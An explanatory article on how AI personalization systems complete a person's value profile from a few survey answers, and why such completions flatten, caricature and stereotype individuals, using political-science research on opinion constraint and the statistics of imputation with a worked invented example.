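# How AI systems misjudge individuals when they infer a full set of values from a few answers

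## What does it mean to complete a value profile from a few answers?

A value profile is a record of one person's values and opinions that an AI system consults when it answers or acts for that person. An assistant might check it before recommending a charity, explaining a ballot measure or drafting a letter to a senator. The person supplies part of the record by answering a few questions, and these are called the known answers. The system infers answers to the questions the person wasn't asked, using the known answers and patterns in other people's answers. This step is called completion, or imputation in statistics.

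Values, opinions and preferences are different, though research often fails to distinguish them. Values are broad priorities such as tradition, achievement or security. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz in treating them as stable principles that hold across situations. An opinion is a position on one issue, such as the death penalty. A preference is a leaning towards one option in a particular task. In an example from *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026), a physical therapist and a patient both ask how to treat back pain, but the therapist wants anatomical detail and the patient wants plain guidance. A system often has evidence of one of these three and infers another from it. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) infers a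 person's values from survey answers, many of them opinions, and then uses the inferred values to predict further answers.

### Why systems guess

The obvious reason to infer answers instead of asking for them is that full questionnaires are long. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's has 57 items and covers only values. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) draws on a dataset with 290 questions about family, politics, religion, work and society. Smartvote, the most popular voting advice application in Switzerland, is a website that matches voters with candidates using a 75-question policy questionnaire. *Estimating the Recommendation Certainty in Candidate-Based Voting Advice Applications* (Bachmann, van der Weijden and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 76% of Smartvote's users submit the questionnaire incomplete, and that 34% answer fewer than 30 questions. People who keep going tend to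 answer less carefully as they tire, which is one reason Xu and colleagues give for asking fewer questions.

However, *Surely Shorter is Better?* (2025) describes an experiment in which a shorter questionnaire raised response rates only slightly and did not clearly improve data quality. That was a formal survey, though. Smartvote users drop out of long questionnaires, and someone who opens an assistant to get a letter written is probably more like them.

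No questionnaire covers everything, so even a user with the patience for a long one will eventually raise something nobody asked her about. The assistant then has to guess what she would want. Assuming she wants what the average person wants is also a guess, and Bose and colleagues point out that a response tuned to the population average fails anyone who deviates from it.

### From two answers to a full profile

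Joan is an invented American. She attends Mass every week, opposes abortion and the death penalty, belongs to a trade union, owns a hunting rifle and wants more immigration. Her views are cross-cutting, meaning they combine positions usually held by opposing camps. An AI assistant asks her only about church and abortion, and she answers truthfully.

The system infers a more general position from those two answers. Bachmann and colleagues use a point on a two-dimensional political map, with one axis running from left to right and the other from liberal to conservative (von Däniken, *A Faster Path to Tailor-Made Voting Advice*). Xu and colleagues' system, VISTA, represents a person by 32 numbers, each with an estimate of its uncertainty. The general position can also be described in prose. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had language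 models infer written value profiles from people's ratings.

The system then works back down from the general position to the unasked questions. On Bachmann and colleagues' map, every question has a weight for each axis (β₁ and β₂) and a constant (α). For a person at the point (x₁, x₂), the probability of a "yes" is

P(yes) = σ(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + α), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Suppose Joan's two answers place her at 0 on the left–right axis and at 2 on the liberal–conservative axis, where higher numbers are more conservative, and the question "Should the country admit more immigrants?" has a weight of −0.8 on the second axis and a constant of 0.2. The sum is −0.8 × 2 + 0.2 = −1.4, and σ(−1.4) is about 0.20. The system therefore gives Joan a 20% chance of saying yes and, if it must record a single answer, records "no".

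Bachmann and colleagues fitted their weights to the answers of candidates for office, because every Smartvote candidate fills in the questionnaire. Their method therefore completes a voter's profile using patterns among politicians, whose views on different issues may well be more strongly correlated than voters' views are.

In the last step, the system uses the profile to shape its reply. Bose and colleagues pass the predicted profile to a separate language model that writes the reply. Poole and Jahanbakhsh, who start from a full questionnaire, multiply the user's score on each value by that value's relevance to the request and give the model only the top two. VISTA converts its 32 numbers into a small adjustment to a language model's internal state. It computes that adjustment from its best estimate alone, so the model's answer doesn't reflect how uncertain the estimate was. If Joan asks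 for help with a letter about an immigration bill, she may get a draft that argues for tighter limits.

No real system produced the completion below, but it is a plausible one.

| Question | In the profile | Joan's real answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attends Mass weekly? | Yes (known) | Yes | – |
| Abortion | Opposed (known) | Opposed | – |
| Death penalty | In favour (guess) | Opposed | Wrong |
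| Immigration | Wants less (guess) | Wants more | Wrong |
| Trade union member? | No (guess) | Yes | Wrong |
| Owns a gun? | Yes (guess) | Yes | Right |

Each of the wrong guesses is reasonable. Only a minority of Americans, 36%, want abortion to be illegal in most or all cases, according to PRRI's *New 50-State Survey Data* (2026). Whitesell's *Unpacking Americans' Opinions on 'Pro-Life' Policies* found that only 33% of the people who hold that view also want capital punishment to be illegal. Catholics as a whole favour the death penalty about as often as all adults do. Catholic World Report puts the figures at 65% and 66%, from the July 2026 survey behind Pew Research Center's *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder* (2026). Support is a little lower among regular churchgoers. In Catholic News Agency's *Poll* (2025), 52% of Catholic voters who attend Mass at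 least weekly support the death penalty for murder, 26% oppose it and 22% are unsure. Guessing "in favour" for a weekly Massgoer is therefore right about half the time, more often than any other single answer would be.

The evidence for the immigration guess is weaker. Catholic News Agency (2025) also reported that a majority of Catholic voters support the broad-scale deportation of immigrants in the country illegally, but that is not quite the same as wanting to admit fewer people. VISTA would probably still make the same mistake, because the main direction along which it adjusts its answers combines religiosity, traditional morality and immigration restriction. Joan's two traditional answers would therefore push its estimate of her towards wanting fewer immigrants.

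The system's guesses about Joan depend a good deal on which type of person it takes her for. The Catechism calls the death penalty "inadmissible" and the US bishops strongly oppose mass deportation. A system that took Joan for a Catholic who follows her bishops might have got both questions right, but the same assumption would have made it wrong about most other Catholics.

### Where researchers have tried it

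Most published examples are experiments. Bachmann and colleagues tested completion on Smartvote data, and Smartvote plans to adopt an adaptive questionnaire. Bose and colleagues tested it for chat assistants, with simulated users. Their system asks five questions, predicts the user's preferences on up to 15 criteria and answers accordingly. In survey research, *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) uses language models to predict the held-out answers of 6,276 members of LISS, a Dutch panel that surveys the same people year after year. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) tests completion on consumers. *Meta-Learning Information-Maximizing Personality Surveys* proposes training a language model to interview people, locate them in "personality space" with few questions and predict the rest.

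In this work, a persona is a description of a person given to a language model so that it answers as that person would. It can be as brief as "a 50-year-old white woman". A digital twin is a language model that uses detailed records of one real person, such as the transcript of a two-hour interview, to predict that person's answers to new questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) nonetheless calls every twin lossy by design, since no set of inputs fully captures a person.

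### Flattening, caricature and stereotyping

Flattening means that the profiles in a set differ from one another less than the real people do. On Whitesell's figures, about 33 of every hundred Americans who want abortion to be illegal want capital punishment to be illegal too. A system that knows only their view on abortion, and picks the most likely answer each time, will record all hundred as supporting the death penalty. Joan then gets the same profile as a woman at her church who does support executions and does want fewer immigrants.

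In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) use "flatten" in a related sense. A language model flattens a group when it speaks as a member of that group and gives too narrow a range of answers. They attribute this to training, which rewards a model for producing more likely text and so discourages it from showing the variety within a group.

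Completed profiles are caricatures when they follow a type, such as a party line, more strictly than its real members do. Whitesell reports that 59% of Republicans want abortion illegal in all or most cases, so at most 59% can hold that view and also support the death penalty. If a system fills in both positions whenever it decides someone is a Republican, it gives that combination to every Republican it handles. Joan's completed profile has the same fault if it gives her the religious conservative position on every question, because real religious conservatives tend to depart from it on at least one.

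*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) defines caricature in free text as writing that both individuates and exaggerates. Text individuates if it can be told apart from what the model writes for an unspecified person, and it exaggerates if the persona's traits crowd out the topic. When GPT-4 commented on computers and electronics as a nonbinary person, for example, it wrote mostly about identity. On this view, individuation alone is not a fault, because some opinions do differ between groups. Joan's profile should differ from the average American's, but it should not fit her type more closely than she does.

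Flattening and caricature often occur together, but not always. Suppose people rate how much immigration they want from 1 (far less) to 5 (far more), and that churchgoers average 2.5 and everyone else 3.5, with a lot of overlap. A system that fills in 3 for everybody flattens them all without caricaturing anyone. One that fills in 1 for every churchgoer and 5 for everyone else caricatures both groups, and its profiles differ more across the whole population than the people do. Joan, a churchgoer who would answer 5, gets a 3 from the first system because it ignores differences between people, and a 1 from the second because it exaggerates the difference between the groups.

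A system stereotypes Joan when it assumes she holds a view because people who resemble her tend to hold it, even if the guess is right. The system guessed that Joan owns a gun because gun ownership is more common among the conservatives she resembles on paper. She does own one, but the system learned nothing about her, and it would have given the same answer for a churchgoing pacifist who looked the same on paper.

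### Her own answers or her group

Concerns about stereotyping usually involve age, sex and race. Wang and colleagues asked four language models from 2023 to answer as people with various demographic identities, then compared their answers with those of 3,200 people. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues argue that such answers resemble what outsiders imagine about a group more than what its members say.

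Completing a profile from a person's own answers starts from better evidence than completing it from demographics. Joan's answer about abortion gives her own view, which millions of people her age don't share. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* builds two versions of each participant's digital twin. One contains little beyond demographics. The other adds the participant's own answers to questions about the type of product and the brand, and to scales that measure individual differences.

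However, predicting her remaining answers also requires information about other people, because her known answers don't imply the rest. Opposing abortion, for example, doesn't imply a view on how many immigrants to admit. One version of Bose and colleagues' system, which they tested on preferences about how an assistant should reply, assumes that the population consists of a fixed number of types. Each type has its own probability for every answer, and within a type the answers are independent of one another. The system uses the known answers to calculate the probability that the person belongs to each type. It then predicts the remaining answers by averaging across the types, weighting each type by that probability.

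Here is how this works for Joan, with invented numbers. There are two equally common types. In the traditional type, 60% attend church weekly, 90% oppose abortion and 20% want more immigration. In the secular type, the figures are 10%, 10% and 70%. Joan's two answers have a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 under the traditional type and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 under the secular one. The chance that she is traditional is therefore 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.01), or about 98%. Her predicted chance of wanting more immigration is 0.98 × 20% + 0.02 × 70% = 21%.

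The system did not use her age, sex or race, but it still sorted her into a group based on her answers and assigned her the group's view. If the assistant had asked about her union membership and immigration instead, the same calculation might well have classified her as secular and led the assistant to tell her that she supports legal abortion.

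## How far do a person's opinions follow from their other opinions?

The assistant in the last example inferred a type from two of Joan's answers, then inferred her view on immigration from that type. That only works if people who agree about church and abortion also tend to agree about immigration. Political scientists have long measured how closely opinions go together, and they have found that the links are fairly weak for most people.

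### Constraint

The usual term for the links between a person's opinions is constraint. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, defined it as how well an observer who learns one of a person's attitudes could predict the others. If constraint is high, someone who opposes expanding Social Security, the US public pension, probably also opposes federal aid to education and steeply progressive taxes.

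Converse compared candidates for the US Congress in 1958 with a national sample of the public that year. Both groups answered questions on seven issues, including federal housing, school funding and foreign aid. For each pair of issues, he calculated a coefficient, which is 0 when the answers are unrelated and 1 when they line up as closely as possible. He then averaged the coefficients, ignoring their signs.

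| Average link between | Candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| A domestic and a foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| An issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

The public's opinions on two domestic issues were less closely linked than candidates' opinions on housing and foreign aid. Some links were also reversed. Candidates who favoured federal aid to education tended to want an active American role abroad (0.35), but members of the public who favoured it were slightly less likely to want one (−0.17). Converse pointed out that an observer who assumed no connection would have judged the public more accurately than one who assumed the candidates' pattern. The same error could affect Bachmann and colleagues' map of Swiss voters, because its weights come from candidates' answers.

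Converse didn't think logic explained much of the constraint he found. In his account, a small number of people combine positions into packages, and others learn them if they follow politics closely enough. He called this knowing "what goes with what", and said a person can know this without knowing why. The packages also change. The American temperance movement looked like a natural ally of the small-town Republican right when Converse was writing, but some eighty years earlier it had important allies on the urban left.

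He also distinguished this kind of constraint, which concerns what people believe at one time, from a dynamic kind, in which changing one belief forces a change in another. Coppock and Green (2022) found no dynamic constraint even in a sample of political elites, whose opinions are consistent at any one time. Their experiment suggests that elites may be consistent because they are more likely to get told off for expressing inconsistent positions. If so, a politician's opinions may be easy to predict from one another even if none of them depends on the others.

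Ordinary citizens did show some constraint. Converse used the term "issue public" for the people who care enough about an issue to have formed a real opinion on it. Among people in the issue publics for both issues in a pair, the correlations were much closer to the candidates'. But different issues interested different people, and few belonged to most of the issue publics. A system that infers one opinion from another is therefore more reliable when the person is politically engaged, or at least cares about both issues.

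### Asking the same people twice

Low constraint has two obvious explanations. People might hold real opinions in unusual combinations, as Joan does, or they might have no opinion on many of the issues and answer more or less at random. Both produce weak correlations in a single survey. To tell them apart, researchers have to ask the same people the same questions again, because people with real opinions should give the same answers the second time.

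Converse studied a panel of people who answered the same questions at intervals of about two years. On a typical question, only 13 people in 20 took the same side both times, when 10 would have done so by flipping coins. You could get 13 if 6 of the 20 had fixed views and the other 14 answered at random, since about 7 of the 14 would repeat their answer by chance. Converse thought something like this was happening. Answers to his most ideological question, about the roles of government and private enterprise in areas such as housing and electricity, almost exactly matched what a mix of people with perfectly stable views and people answering at random would produce. He concluded that most people's unusual combinations of answers were not well-organised personal belief systems.

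He did not calculate how much of the variation in people's answers each explanation accounts for, but Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan did in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability* (2018). They reanalysed data from the survey behind Broockman's *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation* (2015), in which 1,137 Americans answered 13 policy questions in January 2014 and 513 of them answered the same questions again in late February. The options described concrete policies, ordered from left to right or right to left. The status quo was in the middle, with the two parties' typical positions on either side and more extreme policies beyond those. Concrete options help because two people can mean different things by "strongly agree".

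Lauderdale and colleagues assume that each answer comes from an underlying score, which is the sum of three parts. For person i, question j and survey wave t,

score = βⱼxᵢ + nᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼₜ.

The first part is ideology. As on the Smartvote map, xᵢ is the person's general position and βⱼ is the weight of that position in the answer to the question, but here there is only one axis. The second part, nᵢⱼ, is idiosyncrasy, the person's own leaning on that question, which is the same in both waves and can't be predicted from their other answers. The last part, eᵢⱼₜ, is instability, which differs between January and February. If Joan's other answers suggest that she wants less immigration, but she asks for more both times, the model attributes the gap mainly to idiosyncrasy. If she asks for more in January and less in February, the model attributes more of the variation to instability.

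The model treats the three parts as independent, so their variances add up to the total variance. Averaged across the issues, ideology accounts for 14% of the variation, idiosyncrasy for 42% and instability for 45% (the sum is 101% because of rounding). These estimates are uncertain by only 3 or 4 percentage points either way. A system that has only people's positions on a left–right scale therefore misses most of what is stable in their opinions.

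The shares also give a rough idea of how accurate completion could be. In this model, the correlation between a person's position and their score on an average question is the square root of the ideology share, √0.14, or about 0.37. Two average questions have only the position in common, so the correlation between their scores is 0.37 × 0.37, or about 0.14. One answer therefore explains about 2% (0.14²) of the variation in the other. A system that knew the person's exact position could explain 14%. An earlier answer to the same question explains much more. The stable share, about 55%, is also the correlation between a person's scores in January and February, so the January score explains about 0.55², or 30%, of the variation in February.

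When Lauderdale and colleagues allowed people to differ on two axes instead of one, the share of variation due to ideology rose from 14% to 24%, and the share due to instability did not change. The second axis accounted for opinions that had looked idiosyncratic on the first. This supports the use of two-dimensional maps like Smartvote's, and VISTA's 32 numbers might capture still more. But two axes still leave more than half of the stable variation unexplained.

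Issues varied widely around these averages. The four most ideological were Medicare (public health insurance for older Americans), taxes, Social Security and health care, all of which concern the size of government. Immigration was the most idiosyncratic. People had fairly stable views on it, and on marijuana, but their position on the left–right axis predicted almost nothing about those views. Opinions about unions were the least stable. Joan's assistant was therefore trying to guess her opinion on an issue where a person's general position is an especially poor guide.

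### What political knowledge changes

Lauderdale and colleagues also divided respondents at the median score on a political knowledge test and let each half have its own ideological dimension.

| Group | Ideology | Idiosyncrasy | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher knowledge | 23% | about 39% | 38% |
| Lower knowledge | 12% | about 37% | 51% |

The idiosyncrasy figures here are what remains after subtracting the other two. They are nearly equal, so knowledgeable people are almost as idiosyncratic as everyone else. The main difference is that their answers are steadier and fit an ideology better.

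Attitudes to guns and unions were the best predictors of other opinions in the half that knew less about politics, but some of the worst in the half that knew more. A system that applied one set of weights to everybody would therefore infer too much or too little from Joan's hunting rifle, depending on which half it had mostly learned from.

Politicians' opinions are far more consistent than citizens', a gap that Converse found in 1958 and that was still there in 2014. Using a single wave of data and the questions that both groups answered, Lauderdale and colleagues estimated that ideology explained 55% of the variation among state legislators and 15% among citizens.

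These numbers depend on the survey. All the issues were prominent, and Lauderdale and colleagues expect that less familiar issues would produce more instability and less of the other two. The people who returned for the second wave knew slightly more about politics than those who didn't, which probably makes the public look a little too ideological and too stable. The shares also depend on the answer options. When the researchers merged all the options on each side of the status quo, ideology rose to 20% and instability fell by the same amount. People were more consistent about which way they wanted policy to move than about how far, so a system has a better chance of guessing the direction of an opinion than its strength.

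Two waves also aren't enough to distinguish a random answer from a real change of mind, although six weeks leaves little time for a real change. The model also doesn't allow for a change of opinion on one issue to cause a later change on another. Nepaul and Stern (2026), in *A Dynamic Discrete Choice Approach to Attitude Stability and Constraint*, model several attitudes together over time to identify which ones influence the rest.

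Vivyan, Lauderdale and Hanretty have since extended the argument to Britain in a book, *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice* (2026), which draws on a large panel survey from 2018–19. They distinguish three accounts of the voter. The "ideological voter" has opinions that a few dimensions can summarise. The "innocent voter" lacks meaningful opinions on most issues, except where they copy their party's. The "idiosyncratic voter" has meaningful opinions on some issues, often in combinations that no ideology predicts. The book concludes that all three accounts explain something important, but that idiosyncratic opinions are widespread and significantly affect people's political choices. A completed profile that leaves these opinions out would therefore miss some of what affects those choices.

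### Why do answers change?

Almost half of the variation in the American data is instability, and political scientists have argued for decades about what it is. The most charitable explanation is measurement error. As Freeder, Lenz and Turney recount in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”* (2019), Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague survey questions could make steady opinions look unsteady, and that a statistical correction for this revealed widespread stability. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder reached a similar conclusion in 2008 by averaging people's answers to many questions on the same broad subject, so that random errors would partly cancel out. The same effect appears in an American panel from 1972 to 1976, where the correlation between people's economic views in the two years averaged 0.43 for single questions and was 0.61 for a scale combining four questions.

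In 1992, John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued instead that people hold conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind. Joan might think of her parish's refugee families one month and of a crowded local school the next, and answer differently without either answer being a mistake. Averaging several questions would reduce this variation too, so the greater stability of averages doesn't show that measurement error caused the changes.

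Freeder and colleagues tested whether people's survey answers change over time because the questions are faulty or because the opinions are unsteady. They reasoned that faulty questions should make nearly everyone's answers unsteady, whereas unsteady opinions should make answers unsteadiest among people who don't know which positions usually go together. They measured this knowledge by checking whether respondents could place the parties or candidates on the correct sides of each other on an issue, in both waves of a survey. Across several American and British panels, with economic views averaged over four questions, the correlation over time was 0.34 for people who got all four placements wrong and 0.82 for people who got them all right. Averaging over more questions barely raised the correlation for the first group. Individuals also tended to be steadier on issues where they knew the parties'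 positions than on those where they didn't.

Freeder and colleagues also found that, on most issues, people who knew their party's position and disagreed with it had unstable views too. Stable opinions mostly belonged to people who knew their party's position and agreed with it. The researchers estimate that only about 20% to 40% of Americans have stable views on a given policy issue. If they are right, many of the people whose combinations of opinions look most individual wouldn't give the same combination if asked again, which counts against the idiosyncratic account.

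Freeder and colleagues' evidence doesn't rule out real idiosyncratic opinions, however. Most of their panels left two years or more between interviews, long enough for people to change their minds, while Lauderdale and colleagues' respondents answered again within about six weeks. Opinions were much more stable in the one panel that Freeder and colleagues ran themselves, which had less than four months between waves. Their multi-question scales also mostly covered economic issues. On abortion, marijuana, women's rights and busing to desegregate schools, people who disagreed with their party did hold stable views. Joan's opposition to abortion is therefore probably as stable as it looks, whichever party she votes for, but her opinion on how the state should fund health care may not be.

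These American data are all at least a decade old. Freeder and colleagues expected opinions to become more stable as more people learned from polarisation where the parties stand, and a survey today might well find that they are.

Each explanation has different consequences for a system completing Joan's profile. If her view is stable but idiosyncratic, the system can learn it only by asking her. If her answers vary because of measurement error, she still has a view, and a clearer question or several questions would reveal it. On Zaller and Feldman's account, she is torn, and a single recorded answer misrepresents her even if it matches what she would have said that day. Where people have no settled opinion, as Freeder and colleagues believe is common, the system has no fixed opinion to infer, but it will still produce an answer, probably from a package of opinions the person has never heard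 of. The system can also appear wrong when it isn't, because someone who rejects its guess in January might have given the same answer in February.

### Are people with mixed views moderates?

A person who gives some left-wing and some right-wing answers ends up near the middle of a left–right scale. So does a person who wants a compromise on everything. If a system stores only their positions on the scale, it can't tell them apart, and it will predict middling opinions for both.

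Broockman argues that political scientists have been making this mistake for years. His questions use seven-point scales, on which 3 is the typical Democratic position, 5 is the typical Republican one, and 4 is something in between, usually the status quo. The options at either end go further than most elected politicians of either party. If Joan chooses 6 on abortion and 2 on immigration, her average is 4, the same as that of a neighbour who chooses 4 on both, but the two women disagree on both issues. A state senator who chooses 5 on both gets the most conservative score possible if the survey offers only a liberal and a conservative option on each issue, although his positions are less extreme than Joan's. In Broockman's terms, an ideology score measures how consistently someone takes one side, and is a poor measure of how extreme their views on particular issues are.

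In his data, about 30% of people chose one of the two most left-wing options on a typical question, but hardly anyone's average across questions was that far left. People with scores near the middle were no more likely than others to support moderate policies. The most educated and politically engaged people tended to have the most moderate views on individual issues, but their ideology scores made them look the most extreme because they consistently took the same side.

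Anthony Fowler and colleagues defended moderates in a 2023 article. According to the Niskanen Center's *Moderate voters matter* (2023), Fowler finds that most Americans' views lie between those of Democratic and Republican elites, and that this isn't because they fail to understand politics. He also argues that moderates are the swing voters who matter in elections.

The argument rests on a statistical model that sorts people into three groups by their answers to yes-or-no questions. In the first group, a person's position on a single left–right axis determines the probability of each answer. In the second, everyone has the same probability of saying yes to a given question, and one answer doesn't help predict another. In the third, people answer at random. The model put about three quarters of voters in the first group, and Fowler and colleagues inferred that those near the middle of the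 axis held centrist views on most issues.

In *“Moderates”*, a reply to Fowler and colleagues, Broockman and Lauderdale (2025) argue that the original model sorted people unevenly. Its ideological group can include people at any position along a line, but its non-ideological group has room for only one pattern of opinion. Economic conservatives who are socially liberal and economic liberals who are socially conservative are equally hard to place on a single line, but they can't both fit in the non-ideological group. In a simulation with 2,500 voters and 100 questions, the model labelled one of these two kinds of voter non-ideological and put many of the other kind near the middle of the ideological group, where they counted as moderates. Broockman and Lauderdale found a similar pattern in the surveys that Fowler and colleagues had used.

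Their reply shows only that this model can't be used to count centrists, not that centrists are rare. Yes-or-no questions make it hard to distinguish someone who wants a compromise from someone with strong views on both sides. Broockman's graded options are better for this, but some of the extreme answers he recorded were probably noise. Freeder and colleagues found that people who don't know the parties' positions are especially likely to give extreme answers in different directions, and their answers change most between interviews. Someone who chooses 6 on one issue and 2 on another might be like Joan, or might choose 3 and 5 next month. The average is 4 either way, so a system can't use it to tell these people apart, and filling in a 4 for Joan on both questions would give her two opinions she doesn't hold.

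## Why does the best statistical guess make people look more typical than they are?

A system could avoid that last mistake by storing more than Joan's average. Another distortion is harder to remove because it comes from making the best statistical guess. Suppose a system had perfect statistics on the population, including how many people hold each view and how closely each pair of answers is linked, and had no bias about churchgoers or anyone else. The profiles it completed would still make people look more typical and more consistent than they are.

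### The best guess is an average

The average answer of the population to one question is the item mean, and the difference between one person's answer and the item mean is that person's deviation. Let Y be Joan's answer to an unasked question, and m the number the system writes down for it. The system doesn't know Y, so it can only choose m to keep the error small on average, across all the people Joan might be. The usual measure is squared error, under which a miss of 2 points counts four times as much as a miss of 1. Shalizi (2024), in *Regression*, splits the expected squared error into two parts:

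E[(Y − m)²] = (E[Y] − m)² + Var(Y).

Here E stands for an average over the population, and Var(Y) is the variance, the average squared deviation. The system can't do anything about the variance, but it can reduce the first part to zero by setting m to E[Y], which is the item mean. If it also knows that Joan gave the answer x to another question, the same reasoning applies within the group of people who gave that answer, and the best guess is

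m = E[Y | X = x].

Given one known answer, the guess with the lowest expected squared error is the conditional mean, which is the average answer to the unasked question among people who gave the same known answer. Shalizi's derivation doesn't assume that the answers follow a bell curve or that one opinion causes the other. A system that learns to minimise squared error therefore learns to give averages, and the average of a varied group is less extreme than many of its members' answers.

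The calculation is simpler if we measure each answer in standard deviations from the item mean. (The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. On a bell curve, about 2% of people are more than two standard deviations above the mean.) If two answers have a straight-line relationship and a correlation of r, the conditional mean of the unknown answer is r times the known answer. Suppose opposing abortion has a correlation of 0.4 with wanting less immigration, and Joan's opposition to abortion is 2 standard deviations above the mean. The system then guesses that her wish for less immigration is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 standard deviations above the mean.

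The guess of 0.8 is the correct average for people who oppose abortion as strongly as Joan does. But their individual answers have a variance of 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 around that average, compared with 1 in the whole population, and the system records 0.8 for all of them. Each guess is 0.4 times a known answer, so across the population the guesses have only 0.4², or 16%, of the variance of the real answers. The system would place someone more than 2 standard deviations above the mean on immigration only if that person were more than 5 above it on abortion, which is true of fewer than one person in three million.

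Now take everyone who really is 2 standard deviations above the mean on immigration. Their opposition to abortion averages only 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the system's guesses about their views on immigration average 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Although the system's guesses are right on average for people who gave a particular known answer, they are on average too close to the mean for people who hold an unusual view.

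A correlation of 0.4 is also high. Lauderdale and colleagues' data imply a correlation of 0.14 between two average policy questions, which would lower the guess for Joan to 0.28.

Van Buuren (2026), in *Predicting missing values. A good idea?*, used simulated data to measure how much variation is lost when gaps are filled with best guesses. He deleted half the values of one variable, replaced them with conditional means, and compared the completed data with the original. When the other variables explained only about a fifth of the variation, the standard deviation fell from 1.04 to 0.82, and the share of cases above the original cutoff for the top tenth fell from 10% to 5.4%. When the other variables explained about four fifths, that share fell only to 9.1%. Half the values in each completed set were still real, so the guesses varied even less than these figures suggest. A value profile that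 a system completes from two answers has far fewer real values to offset the narrow spread of the guesses, and political opinions are usually closer to the first case, where the other variables predicted little.

### Why the guesses agree with one another too well

So far the system has only flattened people. It produces caricature in the same step, once it fills in more than one answer.

Suppose the assistant knows that Joan scores 2 standard deviations above the mean on abortion and has to guess her views on immigration and the death penalty. Each has a correlation of 0.4 with views on abortion, so the assistant guesses 0.8 for both. For someone at −1 on abortion, it guesses −0.4 for both. The two guesses are equal for everyone, so their correlation across the population is exactly 1. If the two opinions are linked only through people's views on abortion, the correlation between people's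 real opinions is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

If answers to two questions follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.16, about 45% of people are above average on one question and below average on the other, but nobody is in the completed profiles. Each guess is milder than many real answers, but the combination is perfectly consistent. If the system then has to record "yes" or "no", that mildness is lost too. Guesses of 0.8 and 0.1 can both become "wants less immigration", and everyone on the same side of the known question gets the same full set of positions.

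A system that predicts a person's missing opinions from their known ones makes opinions look more connected than they are, while one that assigns everyone the average answer makes them look less connected. *Ad-hoc solutions*, part of van Buuren's textbook on missing data, shows both effects in measurements of ozone and sunlight, where 24% of the ozone readings are missing. The correlation between the two was 0.35 among the complete readings. Filling the gaps with the average ozone level lowered it to 0.30. Predicting the missing ozone from sunlight raised it to 0.39, because the predicted points all lie on a straight line and so have a correlation of 1 among themselves.

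Language models may add exaggerations of their own, but this excess consistency needs nothing more than correct averages.

### One or two hidden dimensions

Most real systems use more than one known answer, and many first reduce the answers to a general position. In *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys*, Zhang, Taylor and colleagues (2019) describe a common version of this approach that, like the Smartvote map, combines a person's position with each question's weights. They note that predicting missing answers from known ones assumes there are only a few underlying dimensions.

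With one dimension, the predicted deviation is the person's position times the question's weight. Suppose the weights are 0.6 for opposing abortion, 0.4 for wanting less immigration and −0.3 for belonging to a union. A person at +1 gets predictions of 0.6, 0.4 and −0.3, and a person at −1 gets the same numbers with the signs reversed. No position on the line predicts both opposing abortion and wanting more immigration, so the model can't represent Joan's combination. Given both answers, the model places her near the middle, beside the neighbour who prefers compromise.

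A second dimension lets the model describe some combinations of views that a single dimension can't. If one axis covers economics and the other covers religion and morality, the model can describe a devout trade unionist. But if views on abortion and immigration both depend mainly on the second axis, it still can't describe a devout trade unionist who wants more immigration.

A system that places people on one or two dimensions and records the likelier answer to each question can produce only a small fraction of the possible profiles. Twenty yes-or-no questions have 2²⁰ possible sets of answers, a little over a million. With one dimension, each question has a point on the line where the likelier answer switches between yes and no. Twenty points divide a line into at most 21 stretches, and everyone in a stretch gets the same profile. With two dimensions, each question's switching point becomes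 a straight line across a map, and twenty lines divide the map into at most 211 regions. The system can therefore produce at most 211 profiles, however many people it handles. Most of the profiles it leaves out cut across its axes in some way.

A person's position on the model's axes explains only part of their opinion. The model sets the rest to zero, which is its average among people with the same position. Lauderdale and colleagues call this remainder idiosyncrasy, and they found it to be larger than the part that one or two axes capture.

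With few known answers, the system also underestimates how far people are from the centre of the map. Zhang and colleagues' method starts by assuming that a new person is at the population average and updates the estimate as answers come in. Suppose every answer has a correlation of 0.4 with a person's position on an axis, which is close to the 0.37 that Lauderdale and colleagues' figures imply. If one answer is 2 standard deviations from the average, the person's estimated position is 0.8 standard deviations from it, and the guess for their next answer is only 0.32. The estimate shrinks once when the system infers the position from the first answer and again when it predicts the next answer from that position. If no known answer is related to an axis, the person stays at the average on it. Adding axes therefore doesn't help much unless the system also asks enough questions to place people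 on them.

### Right on most questions, wrong about the person

A profile can contain several errors even when most of the guesses in it are right. Suppose a system makes 20 yes-or-no guesses about Joan, each with a 75% chance of being correct, and the errors are independent. The profile will contain 20 × 0.25 = 5 errors on average. The chance that all 20 guesses are correct is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, and only about 9% of profiles would have two errors or fewer. To have an even chance of getting a whole profile right, the system would need to be correct on each question nearly 97% of the time.

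Errors in real profiles are unlikely to be independent, because a system that misplaces someone on its map will tend to be wrong about that person on many questions at once. The average stays at 5 errors, but more profiles are nearly perfect and more are very bad. In the extreme case, three quarters of people would get a perfect profile and the rest would get one that was wrong on every question. Accuracy would still be 75%, and Joan couldn't tell from that figure which group she was in.

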